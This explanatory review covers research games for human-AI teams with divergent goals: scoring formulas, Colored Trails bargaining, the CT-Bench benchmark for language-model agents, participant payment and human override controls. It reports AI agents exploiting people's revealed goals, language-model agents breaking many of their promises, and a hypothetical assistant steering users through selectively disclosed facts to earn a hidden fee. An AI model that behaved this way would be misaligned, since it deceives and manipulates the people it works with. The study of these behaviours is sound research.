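# Experimental games for human-AI teams with differing goals, and what they show about AI explanations

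## What is a human-AI teamwork testbed, and when do teammates' goals diverge?

In human-AI teamwork, at least one person and at least one AI system work on the same task, and the result depends on both. In a simple case, a worker and a robotic arm fit a car door to its frame. In a more complex one, a person directs a group of AI agents in a search and rescue mission. Both examples come from Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025), which summarizes a University of Michigan review of the field. Researchers who study such teams usually start by building a short game or simulation. They give a volunteer an AI partner in it, change one thing about the partner and measure what the pair achieves. A testbed is a game or simulation that they can reuse in this way, together with its agents, interface and data recording. Some of the literature calls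 it a synthetic task environment.

In most of these games, the human and the AI pursue the same goal. In others, the AI earns its own points or values the same result differently. This difference matters when judging whether explaining its actions makes an AI a better partner, because an explanation can help a partner with the same goal plan, but it can also steer a partner whose goal is different.

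### The parts of a testbed

Blocks World for Teams, developed by researchers at Delft University and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, has all the usual parts of a testbed in a simple form. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes it in a survey of testbeds for the company Sonalysts. The task is to carry coloured blocks from a set of rooms to a drop zone in a fixed order, as fast as possible. The human steers one bot, and AI agents can steer the others. Players see a room's contents only while their bot is inside, and the chat window allows only pre-written messages. The score is how fast the team completes the sequence, and a log stores the performance data. A player could probably finish the job alone, but cooperation makes it quicker.

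Every testbed has a task, a human role, an AI agent, an interface, a score and a log, and an experimenter can change one of these while keeping the others fixed. The log can record much more than finishing times. For example, the Minecraft testbed in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) records the state of the human, the AI and the game world from when both players join until the mission succeeds or fails, so that the human can review it afterwards.

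The main reason for using games is to isolate causes. In a workplace, the software, staff, workload and stakes all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the result. *Pairit* (2026), which presents a platform for live sessions with any mix of people and AI agents, describes the purpose of such experiments as testing the causal effects of design choices. The other reason is cost. *A Minecraft Based Simulated Task Environment for Human AI Teaming* recommends the game as a cheap way to look for answers before anyone invests heavily in real-world trials.

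Under the criteria in Asiala and his co-authors' survey, a game would be less suitable as a testbed if players needed hours to become competent, because clumsy play can obscure the effect being studied. Long rounds also limit how much data a study can collect. Commercial games may not connect to AI agents. *Overcooked! 2*, a cooking game with heavy time pressure, does not, so researchers who used the unmodified version had to simulate the AI's part. Other groups wrote their own versions, such as Overcooked-AI, in which one human and one agent make soup.

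All this makes the testbeds less realistic. The Michigan team examined 103 testbeds from 235 studies and found that 58 of the testbeds paired a single human with a single agent. Only eight had many humans and many agents, and relations within the teams stayed the same throughout.

### Which teams researchers have studied

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a typology from the University of York, groups 54 experimental studies from 53 papers by four characteristics: how much team members depend on one another, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how information flows. Five types had three or more studies each.

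| Team type | Studies | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI recommends and the human decides | Classifying images |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One human and one AI go back and forth, typically because neither can do every step | A kitchen in which each controls part of the cooking |
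| Paired equanimity | 4 | One human and one AI have the same role and lead jointly | Two players passing and shooting in the car-football game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role | A quiz team that must agree on an answer |

Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about one type may not apply to another, even when both consist of one human and one AI. They also looked for negotiation among the tasks and found none, because the human and the AI did not intentionally hold opposing views in any team.

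That gap exists partly because human-AI teams are usually defined as having a common goal, and the search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. Experiments in which people bargain with computer players, such as those using the chip-trading board game Colored Trails, are mostly described in other terms. Within the teaming literature, Asiala and colleagues do list conflict between individual and team goals as a desirable feature of a task, but they added that item themselves rather than drawing it from their surveys of experts.

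"Common goal" is also a loose phrase, and Hughes and Habli ask at what level of abstraction the goal should be shared. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the level matters. After an earthquake, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company arrange the delivery of medical aid. They all share the objective of effective delivery, but their priorities conflict when someone has to decide where the first truck goes. The charity prefers to go by need, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company considers its costs and contracts.

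### Objectives and payoffs

Game theory describes goals more exactly, using an objective, or reward function, which is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. A player tries to maximise that value. In Blocks World for Teams, for example, a faster finish has a higher value. An AI agent's "goal" need mean no more than this. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers can usually rewrite the reward function and train a new agent on it. In their illustrative grid game, a soldier's goal could be to protect a farmer or only to kill skeletons.

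In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score. In a small example from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), a human and an AI each walk to a goal on a grid, and they earn nothing if they collide or reach goals of different types. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team in which each player receives a bonus for each goal that player scores. Everyone still wants to win, but a striker has a reason to shoot when a pass would be better. The remaining games are pure conflict, in which one side gains only what the other loses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that these make up a small part of a well-known classification of simple games.

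The human's and the AI's goals diverge when the game allows two outcomes such that one player prefers the first to the second and the other does not. Players can have separate scores without having divergent goals. For example, if the AI earns ten points whenever the human earns one, both players rank the outcomes the same way.

An explanation is information the AI gives about why it acts or advises as it does, including its goals, reasons, plans or beliefs. For example, the soldier in the grid game might announce that it will cross the bridge because a skeleton is coming. Joint performance is what the human and the AI achieve together. For the football team, it could mean matches won or total bonuses paid, and when goals differ, the experimenter has to choose which to measure.

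The two kinds of game also test different skills. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, use driving to distinguish coordination from cooperation. Drivers coordinate by choosing the same side of the road, and they cooperate by keeping to it even when overtaking would save them time. A common-payoff game tests only coordination. Outside the laboratory, an AI teammate may fail to cooperate for reasons that do not apply to an employee: its response to incentives is less clear, it lacks the common sense to fill gaps in an instruction, and the company that provides it has its own interests.

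### Four causes of the same disagreement

People often describe any clash between a user and an AI as a difference in goals, but it can have other causes. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, discuss a personal assistant with access to a user's calendar and email that has to organise a busy week. Suppose a family dinner on Thursday conflicts with a client call, and the assistant moves the dinner to Friday, but the user would have moved the call. At least four causes could explain the assistant's choice.

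The assistant may have its own payoff. For example, its provider might collect a fee from the restaurant for Friday bookings. The fee is worth nothing to the user, who needs an explanation that discloses it and what the assistant would have proposed without it, rather than more detail about Friday's menu.

The assistant may also gain nothing for itself but weigh the same outcomes differently from the user. Reward weights are numbers that set how much each aspect of an outcome counts in an objective. Suppose moving the dinner is worth 4 for family and 9 for work, and moving the call is worth 9 for family and 4 for work. A user who weights family at 0.7 and work at 0.3 values moving the dinner at 5.5 and moving the call at 7.5. An assistant with the weights reversed values them at 7.5 and 5.5. A reward explanation helps here by setting out what the assistant is trying to achieve and how it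 trades one aim against another, so the user can correct the weights or overrule the choice.

In a third case, the assistant shares the user's objective but does not know what it is. For example, it may have inferred that the user puts work first because the user has never missed a client call. Researchers model this situation as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an agent pursue a shared reward that is initially unknown to the agent. To explain itself well, the assistant should state its inference and the evidence for it, then ask whether the inference is right, because the user has the missing information.

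Finally, the user and the assistant may have the same goals but disagree about a fact. For example, the assistant may believe from an old email that the client is travelling on Friday, when the user knows the trip is off. The assistant should then state what it believes and give the source. A technique called model reconciliation does this systematically by computing explanations from the differences between the agent's model of the task and the person's.

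An AI has divergent goals in the strict sense only if it has its own payoff or its own weights. If it doesn't know the user's objective or has a fact wrong, both objectives rank the outcomes alike, and better information can remove the disagreement. Wrong weights and a wrong guess about the user's weights are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both produce the same choice for the same apparent reason. The user can distinguish them by correcting the AI. If the user says that family comes first, an assistant that serves the user's objective revises its estimate and moves the dinner back, while one with fixed weights of its own keeps its plan. The user sees only the calendar, but an experimenter knows the AI's objective and information, having set both.

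Mirsky and colleagues also distinguish disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. These categories do not match the four causes one to one. Two partners with the same objective and facts can still propose different plans, such as a shorter call or a later dinner, and need only compare them. Partners with different weights disagree about priorities. Mirsky and colleagues argue that people may legitimately rank values differently, so a disagreement need not be anyone's error. They add that a single blended recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed.

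### Two expectations about explanations

The hope is that explanations let partners coordinate. Gyevnar and Towers sketch how this would work in their grid game when a human controls the farmer. The soldier announces that it will cross the bridge to meet an approaching skeleton, so the human moves closer and keeps farming under its protection. Over many such exchanges, the final score should rise. Without the announcement, the two might stay side by side and leave the fields untended. This example illustrates how an explanation could change what the human does next, but it is not an experimental result.

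The opposite expectation is that explanations distract, or persuade without informing. Reading them takes attention, which is scarce in a timed game. Mirsky and colleagues add that a fluent rationale can make people accept a recommendation without showing what it is based on. They cite evidence that language models' written reasoning can omit factors that influenced their answers, and that explanations do not consistently produce complementary performance, meaning a better result than either the human or the AI achieves alone. The worry is more serious when goals diverge, because an assistant can change a person's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. For example, the assistant with the Friday fee could truthfully mention that the restaurant is quieter on Fridays.

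A test of these expectations has to vary the explanation and nothing else. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), participants built houses in Minecraft with three agents. The experimenters told them the agents were different, but all three ran the same programming and differed in the explanatory support that came with them, in random order. Participants also filled in questionnaires on trust and on how fluently the team worked. Gyevnar and Towers consider such ratings insufficient by themselves. Given these two expectations, an explanation that coordinates and one that merely persuades could both raise trust, so the experimenter also has to look at what the pair does.

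## How do rules and scoring give the human and the AI different goals?

An experimenter can change the players' goals by changing only the scoring. In Blocks World for Teams, both players want the team to deliver its blocks quickly. If players instead earned a point for each block they delivered themselves, each would gain by reaching the next block before the other. Scoring can also separate players' interests in other ways, and the rules can hide one player's goal from the other.

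### Own points and team points

Separate scores are the simplest case. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, players form alliances while each tries to win alone. Most working teams are less extreme, because their members care about both their own results and the group's. A designer can represent this mixture with one formula:

U_i = own points + λ × team points

Here U_i is the objective of player i, and λ (lambda) is how many of its own points the player would give up for one team point. When λ is 0, the players have separate scores, and each gains from helping the other only if doing so also earns it points. As λ rises, team points count for more, and the players agree on how to rank more of the outcomes. Their objectives are identical only if the designer removes individual points altogether.

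In the football team with individual scoring bonuses, suppose a human striker can shoot, with a 30% chance of a goal, or pass to an AI teammate who would score 50% of the time. Whoever scores earns one own point, and any goal is worth one team point. Shooting is worth 0.3 + 0.3λ to the striker and passing is worth 0.5λ, so the striker should pass only if λ is above 1.5. The AI prefers the pass whatever λ is, because it cannot score from the striker's shot. So the two players disagree when λ is 1 and agree when λ is 2, although own points still count for both.

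The threshold depends on the situation as well as the formula. If the teammate's chance of scoring were only 35%, the striker would do better to shoot whenever λ was below 6. The same λ can produce a conflict at one moment of a game and none at the next, so a designer has to check λ against the choices players will face.

In Coins, a two-player game that McKee and colleagues used with human participants, the conflict comes from how players collect points. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear on a small grid. In the standard version, a player earns one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Suppose ten coins of each colour appear. If both players take only their own colour, each finishes with 10 points. If each takes five coins of each colour, each earns 10 points and loses 10, finishing with zero.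 If one player takes only its own colour while the other takes all ten of its own coins and five of its partner's, the first finishes with −5 points and the second with 15.

Coins does not require the players to trade or plan together, so it mostly tests restraint. A player who cares only about their own points should take every coin within reach. If the team points in the formula above are the sum of both scores, a coin of the other player's colour is worth 1 − λ, because taking it adds one point to the player's own score and lowers the team total by one. A player with λ above 1 leaves such coins alone. A human partner can observe this behaviour without the AI stating its goals.

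### Different weights on the same outcomes

Two players can also disagree when neither has a separate score. Suppose a human and an AI travel together and must choose a route. The safe route takes 6 minutes. The fast route takes 2 minutes but carries a 0.3 probability of losing 10 health points, an expected loss of 3. Both players want to lose as little time and health as possible, but the human gives health a weight of 0.8 and time a weight of 0.2, and the AI has these weights reversed. The human therefore prefers the safe route, and the AI prefers the fast one.

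| | Safe route | Fast route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's expected cost | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8 | Safe |
| AI's expected cost | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 | Fast |

To find where the choice changes, let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on time. The weighted loss is then 6(1 − w) for the safe route and 2(1 − w) + 3w, or 2 + w, for the fast route. The two are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. Players take the safe route if their health weight is above that value and the fast route if it is below.

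The difference between two players' weights therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they will disagree. Players with health weights of 0.6 and 0.9 both take the safe route, while players with weights of 0.55 and 0.6 choose differently. An experimenter who sets the weights far apart may still see no disagreement if both players prefer the same option in every choice the game offers.

If the probability of injury is p, the preferred route changes at a health weight of 4/(4 + 10p). The AI prefers the fast route even if injury is certain. At p = 0.1 the threshold is 0.8, which is the human's health weight in the example, so the human has no preference between the routes. At any lower risk, the human also prefers the fast route. An experimenter can therefore keep both sets of weights fixed and vary p between rounds, so that the human and the AI agree in some rounds and disagree in others. A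 reconnaissance game used in research on human-robot trust has a similar trade-off between health and time.

The formula also shows how a factual error can look like a difference in weights. An AI with the human's weights would choose the fast route if it wrongly estimated the risk at 0.05, because it would then calculate an expected cost of 0.8 instead of 1.2.

In the route example the players share one outcome, so one of them has to give way. When they can divide an outcome between them, different weights can help both. Deal or No Deal, the bargaining game in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has two players split a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items and scores the total value of what it receives. Suppose the pool is two hats and two balls, the human values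 a hat at 4 and a ball at 1, and the AI values a hat at 1 and a ball at 4. Splitting each kind of item evenly gives both players 5 points. Giving the human both hats and the AI both balls gives each of them 8. To find the better deal, they need to learn something about each other's values. In that study, the best agents and their human partners reached about the same combined score as pairs of humans.

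### Colored Trails

Some games hide a goal from only one side. In a scout exploration game, the AI scouts start without knowing what their human commander values. In other games, both players have something to hide. Of these, Colored Trails, which dates from 2004, has the longest record in human-AI research. The Colored Trails project page describes a rectangular board of coloured squares for two or more players. Every version has a numeric scoring function, so researchers can change the goals by changing the function.

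*A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011) uses a two-player version with private goals. Each player has coloured chips and a goal square. To move to a neighbouring square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour. Both players can see the whole board and all the chips, but each knows only its own goal. Each player also sees two squares that are equally likely to be the other player's goal. Each player lacks one or two of the chips it needs, and the other player has them.

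Both players first decide, at the same time, whether to reveal their goals. The software then picks one player at random to propose an exchange of chips. If the other player accepts, the software transfers the chips, moves both players as close to their goals as their chips allow, and ends the game. A player who rejects the proposal can make one counter-offer. If the first player rejects the counter-offer, the game ends without a deal, and both players move as far as their original chips allow.

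The scoring formula is:

Score = 100 for reaching the goal + 5 × chips left − 10 × squares short of the goal

Peled and colleagues give an example with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice needs two green chips to reach her goal, and Bob needs one purple chip. Bob first offers two green chips for two purple ones. Alice rejects this and asks for four green chips in return for one purple chip.

| Result | Alice | Bob | Total |
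|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Bob's offer | 195 | 205 | 400 |
| Alice's counter-offer | 210 | 190 | 400 |

The table shows why this is a mixed-motive game. Either deal takes both players to their goals and adds 240 points to their combined score, so both are much better off agreeing. But once both can reach their goals, the total stays at 400 however they divide the spare chips. Each extra chip for Alice lowers Bob's score by 5 points, so each player prefers the deal they proposed. If either demands too much and the other refuses, they lose the whole 240-point gain.

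### Revealing a goal before bargaining

Peled and colleagues call games of this kind revelation games, because players choose whether to disclose private information before they bargain. Revealing a goal makes it easier to find a deal that works, but it also shows the other player the smallest offer that would be enough. In the example, Bob has revealed his goal, so Alice knows that one purple chip is enough for him and offers no more than that in her counter-offer.

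Revealing a goal is also a very simple explanation. Peled, Gal and Kraus (2014), in *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games*, the longer journal version, note that it explains a player's later offers. In the 2011 study's training data, people revealed their goals in fewer than half of the games. On the same board, they did so 46% of the time when they lacked two chips and 37% when they lacked one. Peled and colleagues suspect that players who needed more chips wanted to justify asking for them. People also bluffed, hiding their goal and asking for more chips than they needed, in 56% to 65% of games, depending on the board and the player's position.

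The AI in these experiments, an agent called SIGAL, used records of earlier games to estimate how likely people were to accept each possible offer, then chose the offer with the best expected result for itself. One version always revealed its goal and another never did, but they otherwise followed the same model, so comparing them isolates the effect of an AI disclosing its goal to a partner with different interests. Disclosure hardly affected the agent's own result. In the 2011 experiment, the agent that revealed its goal gained an average of 114 points over what it would have had without a deal, and the other gained 118, a difference that was not statistically significant.

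The agent's model of human players is consistent with this. It uses a logistic curve, so the weight on each yes-or-no feature corresponds to a change in the odds that a person accepts an offer. With the rest of the offer held fixed, the odds were about 29% higher if the person receiving the offer had revealed their own goal, and about 4% higher if the proposer had revealed its goal. The offer's value to the person had a large effect, and people disliked offers that gave the proposer more than they got.

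When people revealed their goals, the agent used the information against them in its opening offers. On the board where one player needed two chips and the other needed one, a SIGAL agent that had not revealed its own goal asked for a gain of 125 points if the person had revealed theirs and 115 if not. In the journal version, which covers more games, the agent's first offers gave it 14 points more than the person if the person had revealed a goal, but 3 points less if not.

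Even so, people gained more on average when playing with SIGAL (112 points) than with another person (91). The agent pursued its own score, but it had learned that greedy offers fail, so its opening proposals gave people 118 points, compared with 96 from human proposers. A second agent instead followed a game-theoretic equilibrium that assumed a perfectly rational opponent. In the last round it offered people 25 points and kept 215 for itself, and people rejected 54% of these offers. An AI with selfish goals can therefore be a good or bad partner, depending on how well it predicts the human.

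The exact size of SIGAL's advantage is uncertain. The 2011 paper compared SIGAL's results with those of only 22 games between people, in which people accepted 14% of other people's final offers. The journal version used all 66 such games, and the figure was 63%. The experimenters told participants that they would face either a computer or a person, but not which. The results therefore show how people bargain with a partner whose goals differ from theirs, but little about how they treat a partner they know to be an AI.

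In a revelation game, a player can disclose the true goal or stay silent, but cannot lie. This restriction also matters for any comparison with explanations in ordinary language. If players could name any goal they liked, the statement would be cheap talk, meaning a message that players can send without penalty and that doesn't bind them. A sensible opponent would have to consider whether the player gained by saying it.

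### Promises, contracts and changing teams

Later versions of Colored Trails put the conflict of interest into other rules. Kraus's survey *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes one version in which agreements are not binding. The players agree on an exchange, send chips simultaneously, and then move. Each can send all, some or none of what it promised. In theory, fully rational players never keep their word. Kraus reports that agents built on that theory usually failed to reach their goals when they played with people. An agent that learned from data how far people in a given country kept agreements did better than human players in Lebanon, Israel and the United States.

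In a three-player version, two service providers compete by making repeated offers to exchange chips with one customer. As the customer, an agent that followed the equilibrium strategy scored higher than people did in the United States, Israel and China, even though it asked providers for far more than human customers did. Kraus suggests that people accepted its demands because they were competing with another provider. As a provider, the same approach did worse than people, apparently because human customers did not always go to their goal even when they had the chips to do so. Adding another player can therefore change how much one side can demand, even if the formula for its score stays the same.

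In *Human-agent teamwork in dynamic environments* (Van Wissen, Gal and colleagues, 2012), participants and computer agents formed groups by negotiating how to divide the reward for a group task, and a member could leave to join another group or start a new one. They had to decide quickly with incomplete information. According to the Colored Trails project page, the reward depended on how far participants completed both individual and group tasks, so the game is a practical case of the formula with λ. The rule for dividing the reward adds a second conflict, because team members who all want the task done can still disagree about their shares.

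People offered agents significantly less of the reward than they offered other people. But they deserted agent-led teams about as often as human-led ones, and their decision to desert depended most on how successful their earlier work with the team's members had been. A study that measured only one of these decisions would have given a one-sided picture of how people treat AI teammates.

The latest version has no human players. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, rebuilt the game as CT-Bench, a benchmark for agents that run on language models. Two players start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. One has 14 red chips, the other has 14 blue, and each also has two green. Players who arrive score 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and the others score 0. The instructions tell each agent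 to maximise its own score, whatever its partner gets.

CT-Bench has a harsher rule for failure than the version with Alice and Bob, who kept 70 and 90 points without a deal because the formula only deducted points for their remaining distance. In CT-Bench, a player who needs the other's help and doesn't get it gets no points. Both players need help on some boards, but on those that Wyse and colleagues call asymmetric, the red player can finish alone and the blue player cannot.

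On those asymmetric boards, the red player can already score 70 by itself. It starts with 16 chips, uses 6 on the shortest path and scores 20 + 5 × 10, so it has no reason to help blue unless it receives something extra. If they agree that blue supplies the chips for two of red's steps and red supplies the chip for one of blue's, red finishes with 75 points and blue with 65, and both are better off than without a deal. In the games without contracts, none of the six models ever reached a result on an asymmetric board that gave both players more than they would score by playing alone.

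The agents had difficulty partly because they had to rely on promises. In the main version, a player agrees to pay for one of its partner's later steps but can break the agreement when the time comes. Players broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game, and a program enforced it. With a contract, the average combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On asymmetric boards, nearly all of the benefit went to the weaker player, whose score rose by 68%, while the stronger player gained nothing significant from its better position.

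Contracts in ordinary language worked less well. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with such a contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a program-enforced contract. The two kinds of contract covered a similar number of steps, but agents with a language contract made fewer further trades and often said that the contract already covered their needs, so they overlooked what they still had to agree on. The evidence comes from copies of the same model playing each other, usually once per board, and the models are not among the strongest of 2026. It is not known whether a human partner would make the same mistake.

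### What it means for an AI to earn points

Points in these games may bring a person money, or at least some satisfaction, but it is less obvious what they give an AI. SIGAL used points to compare offers, and its objective was not exactly the score on the screen because its designers adjusted the calculation to make it avoid risks. A CT-Bench agent's goal is an instruction in the text given to the model. An agent can also act against a human's interests without having a score of its own. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021), people and agents swapped places in a network to form connected groups of one colour. The people were rewarded for putting their own group first, while the agents followed a decision rule derived from an earlier, purely cooperative game between humans.

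None of this changes how the AI plays, since the agent behaves the same whether or not anybody benefits from its points, but it can change how the human plays. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* describes an online experiment that tested this. In one part, participants played the Dictator Game, in which they decided how much money to give to a machine that had no say. The researchers told some participants that a human "token player" would receive whatever the machine earned, and told others nothing about where the money would go.

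People were almost twice as willing to share when they knew that a human would get the machine's earnings as when they had no information about who would. They were also more generous than when they knew that nobody would get the earnings. With no information, they tended to assume whatever justified keeping the money. The machine makes no decisions in the game, so its behaviour cannot explain the difference.

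The result makes many other experiments harder to compare. The institute's researchers reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines and found that the studies handled the machine's payoff very differently. Some used a token player, some said that nobody would receive the money, and others didn't specify. The low offers to agents in the team-formation study might partly reflect what participants believed about who would get the agents' share. If two studies find different levels of cooperation with an AI, the cause could be what the instructions said about the AI's payoff rather than the AI or its explanations.

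It also means that an AI with "its own interests" may be collecting points for nobody, or for a company or another person. If the points go to nobody, the human has little reason to be fair to the AI. If they go to a company or another person, a selfish choice by the human hurts someone. This second situation is closer to the assistant whose provider earns a fee from a restaurant, and an experimenter studying such an assistant should tell participants who receives the fee.

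### Paying the participants

The scoring formula on the screen sets a participant's goal only if the participant cares about the score. Researchers usually try to ensure this by paying participants, commonly a fixed amount, an amount based on their own points, or an amount based on the team's points. The choice of payment can strengthen or remove the conflict that the rules set up.

Peled and colleagues gave students a fixed amount of course credit, so a student who scored 210 received the same as one who scored 70. They considered this sufficient because they wanted to build an agent that negotiates well, not to explain people's incentives. The participants clearly cared about the points to some degree, since they bluffed and rejected unfair offers, but the experimenters could not control how much. In the journal version, students averaged 123 points and accepted 59% of first offers, while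 workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 109 points and accepted 75%. Someone who earns a living from short online tasks might well prefer a quick deal to a good one, which would make time part of that person's goal even though the scoring formula leaves it out.

Paying people for their own points brings their interests closer to the goals the rules give them. If Alice receives a cent for each point, her counter-offer is worth 15 cents more to her than Bob's offer, so she has a reason to hold out for it. Takko and colleagues' reward for putting one's own group first served the same purpose. Payments can also set λ directly. A participant who gets 10 cents for each of their own points and 5 cents for each team point has a λ of 0.5.

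Paying the human for the team's total can remove the difference in goals. Suppose the experimenters paid Alice according to the sum of both scores. Bob's offer and her counter-offer both add up to 400, so she would earn the same from either and could accept the first. The screen would still show two scores, and the AI in Bob's place would still be trying to maximise its own, but Alice would have no financial reason to resist it. If the human striker's bonus were for team goals, the striker would always pass, which serves the AI's goal. In Coins, a participant who earned money for the total would leave the partner's coins alone. An experimenter who then found that an explanation had produced harmonious play would have tested it on two players with little to disagree about.

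Likewise, telling participants that health counts for 0.8 and time for 0.2 does not make them weigh imaginary injuries that way. An experimenter can impose the weights by deducting 8 cents for each health point lost and 2 cents for each minute, so the safe route costs 12 cents on average and the fast route 28. A flat bonus for finishing the mission would not impose them, because participants would lose nothing by following the AI down the fast route. The experimenter can instead let participants keep their own priorities and measure these before the game. This is more realistic, but the experimenter no longer controls how far the human's goals differ from the AI's, and some participants may agree with the AI from the start.

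## What does the participant see, and how can they influence the AI?

Scoring and payment can set up a conflict between the players, but participants can respond only to what they notice. Suppose two groups play the route game with the same AI, which puts a weight of 0.8 on time. One group sees only the map. The other also has a panel showing the AI's weights and a button for overruling the AI. If the second group loses less health, the panel, the button or both may be the reason. Both groups therefore need the same controls. Those controls also have to be useful, because participants gain little from knowing the AI's weights if they can't change its behaviour or their own.

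### Scores and map marks

In Overcooked-AI, both players earn the same points for each soup, so one number on the screen is enough. When the players have separate scores, the designer can show the human's own score, the AI's, the team's or all of them. If the AI's score rises while the team's does not, this suggests to the human that the AI has its own payoff. But the human can't see how much weight the AI gives each score. In the football example, a human who watched an AI striker pass could work out that its λ was above 1.5 only if they also knew both players' chances of scoring.

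Participants can read a score at a glance, but showing a partner's score in the corner of the screen may also lead them to compare it with their own throughout the game. People made a similar comparison in Colored Trails, where they disliked offers that gave the proposer more than they got.

A mark on the map can show where the AI is heading, which helps the human avoid going after the same block or victim. The human can't learn much about the AI's goal from the mark, because the AI could be taking the fast route either because it gives more weight to speed than to safety or because it misjudged the risk. Drawing the whole planned path gives the human more evidence but also more to check, and the path can change at any moment. For example, some agents in Overcooked-AI recalculate their path at every step of the game.

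Asiala and colleagues describe ASIST Saturn+, a search and rescue game in Minecraft in which three people, sometimes with an AI adviser, look for victims in a collapsed building. Only the player acting as engineer knows which rooms are likely to trap a teammate. Players can put a marker at the entrance to such a room or beside a victim, and the software records whether each marker is there and whether a victim's marker matches the type of injury. Researchers can therefore measure what players have told one another without interpreting their conversation.

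### Messages and when they appear

Many game messages leave out the AI's goal, even though words can state one directly. For example, one AI agent for Minecraft answers a player's instruction in the chat window with a conversational reply and the command it is about to carry out. This is a status explanation, a short statement of what the AI is doing now, without its reasons or later plans. Players can read it quickly, but they still won't know whether the AI would abandon the job for a higher-priority goal.

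A designer also has to decide what messages the players and the AI can send. In ASIST Dragon, the planned successor to Saturn+, an AI adviser sends chat messages, and players respond by choosing from fixed options. Fixed replies are quick to use and easy to count, but a player can't ask a question that the designer didn't foresee. Free text lets players ask anything, but it also lets an AI with its own interests make false claims. A designer who wants to rule out lies, as in the revelation games, can restrict the AI to messages that the software has checked against the AI's real objective.

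Players can watch the map while listening to speech, but they can't skim it or go back to it. Text stays on the screen, but players have to look away from the game to read it. Experimenters have compared speech and text in games with a shared goal.

The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its medium. A panel that is always visible is available at any time, but players must keep checking it or learn to ignore it. A message triggered by an event, such as a change of plan, arrives when it is relevant but interrupts the player. An explanation on request takes none of the player's attention until they ask for it, but they have to know there is something to ask about.

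Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that this last condition often fails. They draw on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. People misjudge all three. Someone who trusts a system because it is usually right sees no point in checking its reasons. Someone using an AI for financial planning may skip a section on its limitations because reading it would make them anxious. After weeks with an assistant, a user may wrongly believe they already know how it works.

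People can also ask for explanations too often. In one of Beretta and Rinzivillo's examples, a user keeps asking a forecasting agent why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will let them prevent the outcome, when nothing they do can affect it. Beretta and Rinzivillo also see a trade-off in when explanations are given. An explanation before the AI acts can help with planning but may overload the user, one during the action allows intervention but divides attention, and one afterwards comes too late to prevent harm.

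The paper reports no experiment, but its argument implies that when partners have different goals, a person who assumes the AI shares theirs has no reason to ask what its goal is. The user whose assistant earns a fee on Friday bookings would be unlikely to ask about the fee. If a study offers explanations only on request and finds no benefit, that may be because few participants asked for them. Comparing participants who asked with those who didn't would not show whether explanations help, since those who ask may be more careful players anyway.

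### Stopping the AI

The simplest control lets the human accept or overrule each recommendation. The human has the final say but must make a decision every time, which suits slow tasks better than a cooking game with orders piling up. The control doesn't reveal the AI's goal, although the human can learn something about it from the kinds of recommendation they keep rejecting. Some games also let the human rate the AI's proposed plans so that the AI can learn from the ratings.

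In faster tasks, the AI can act by itself until the human takes over, as a driver can in a self-driving car. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) models this situation. At any step, the human can take control from the agent for h steps at a cost of c, which discourages needless interventions. In the route example, the human's expected cost is 2.8 on the fast route and 1.2 on the safe one, so taking over is worthwhile if c is less than 1.6. But to make this calculation, the human must predict what the agent will do.

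Menkes and colleagues doubt that a driver could read an explanation of each situation and decide at once whether to intervene. They propose explaining the agent's overall policy beforehand, by showing the driver a few recorded episodes of its behaviour. The driver can then watch them when nothing else needs attention, but the choice of episodes becomes important. A clip of a car changing lanes for no reason on an empty road would show odd behaviour, but it would not help the driver decide when to take over.

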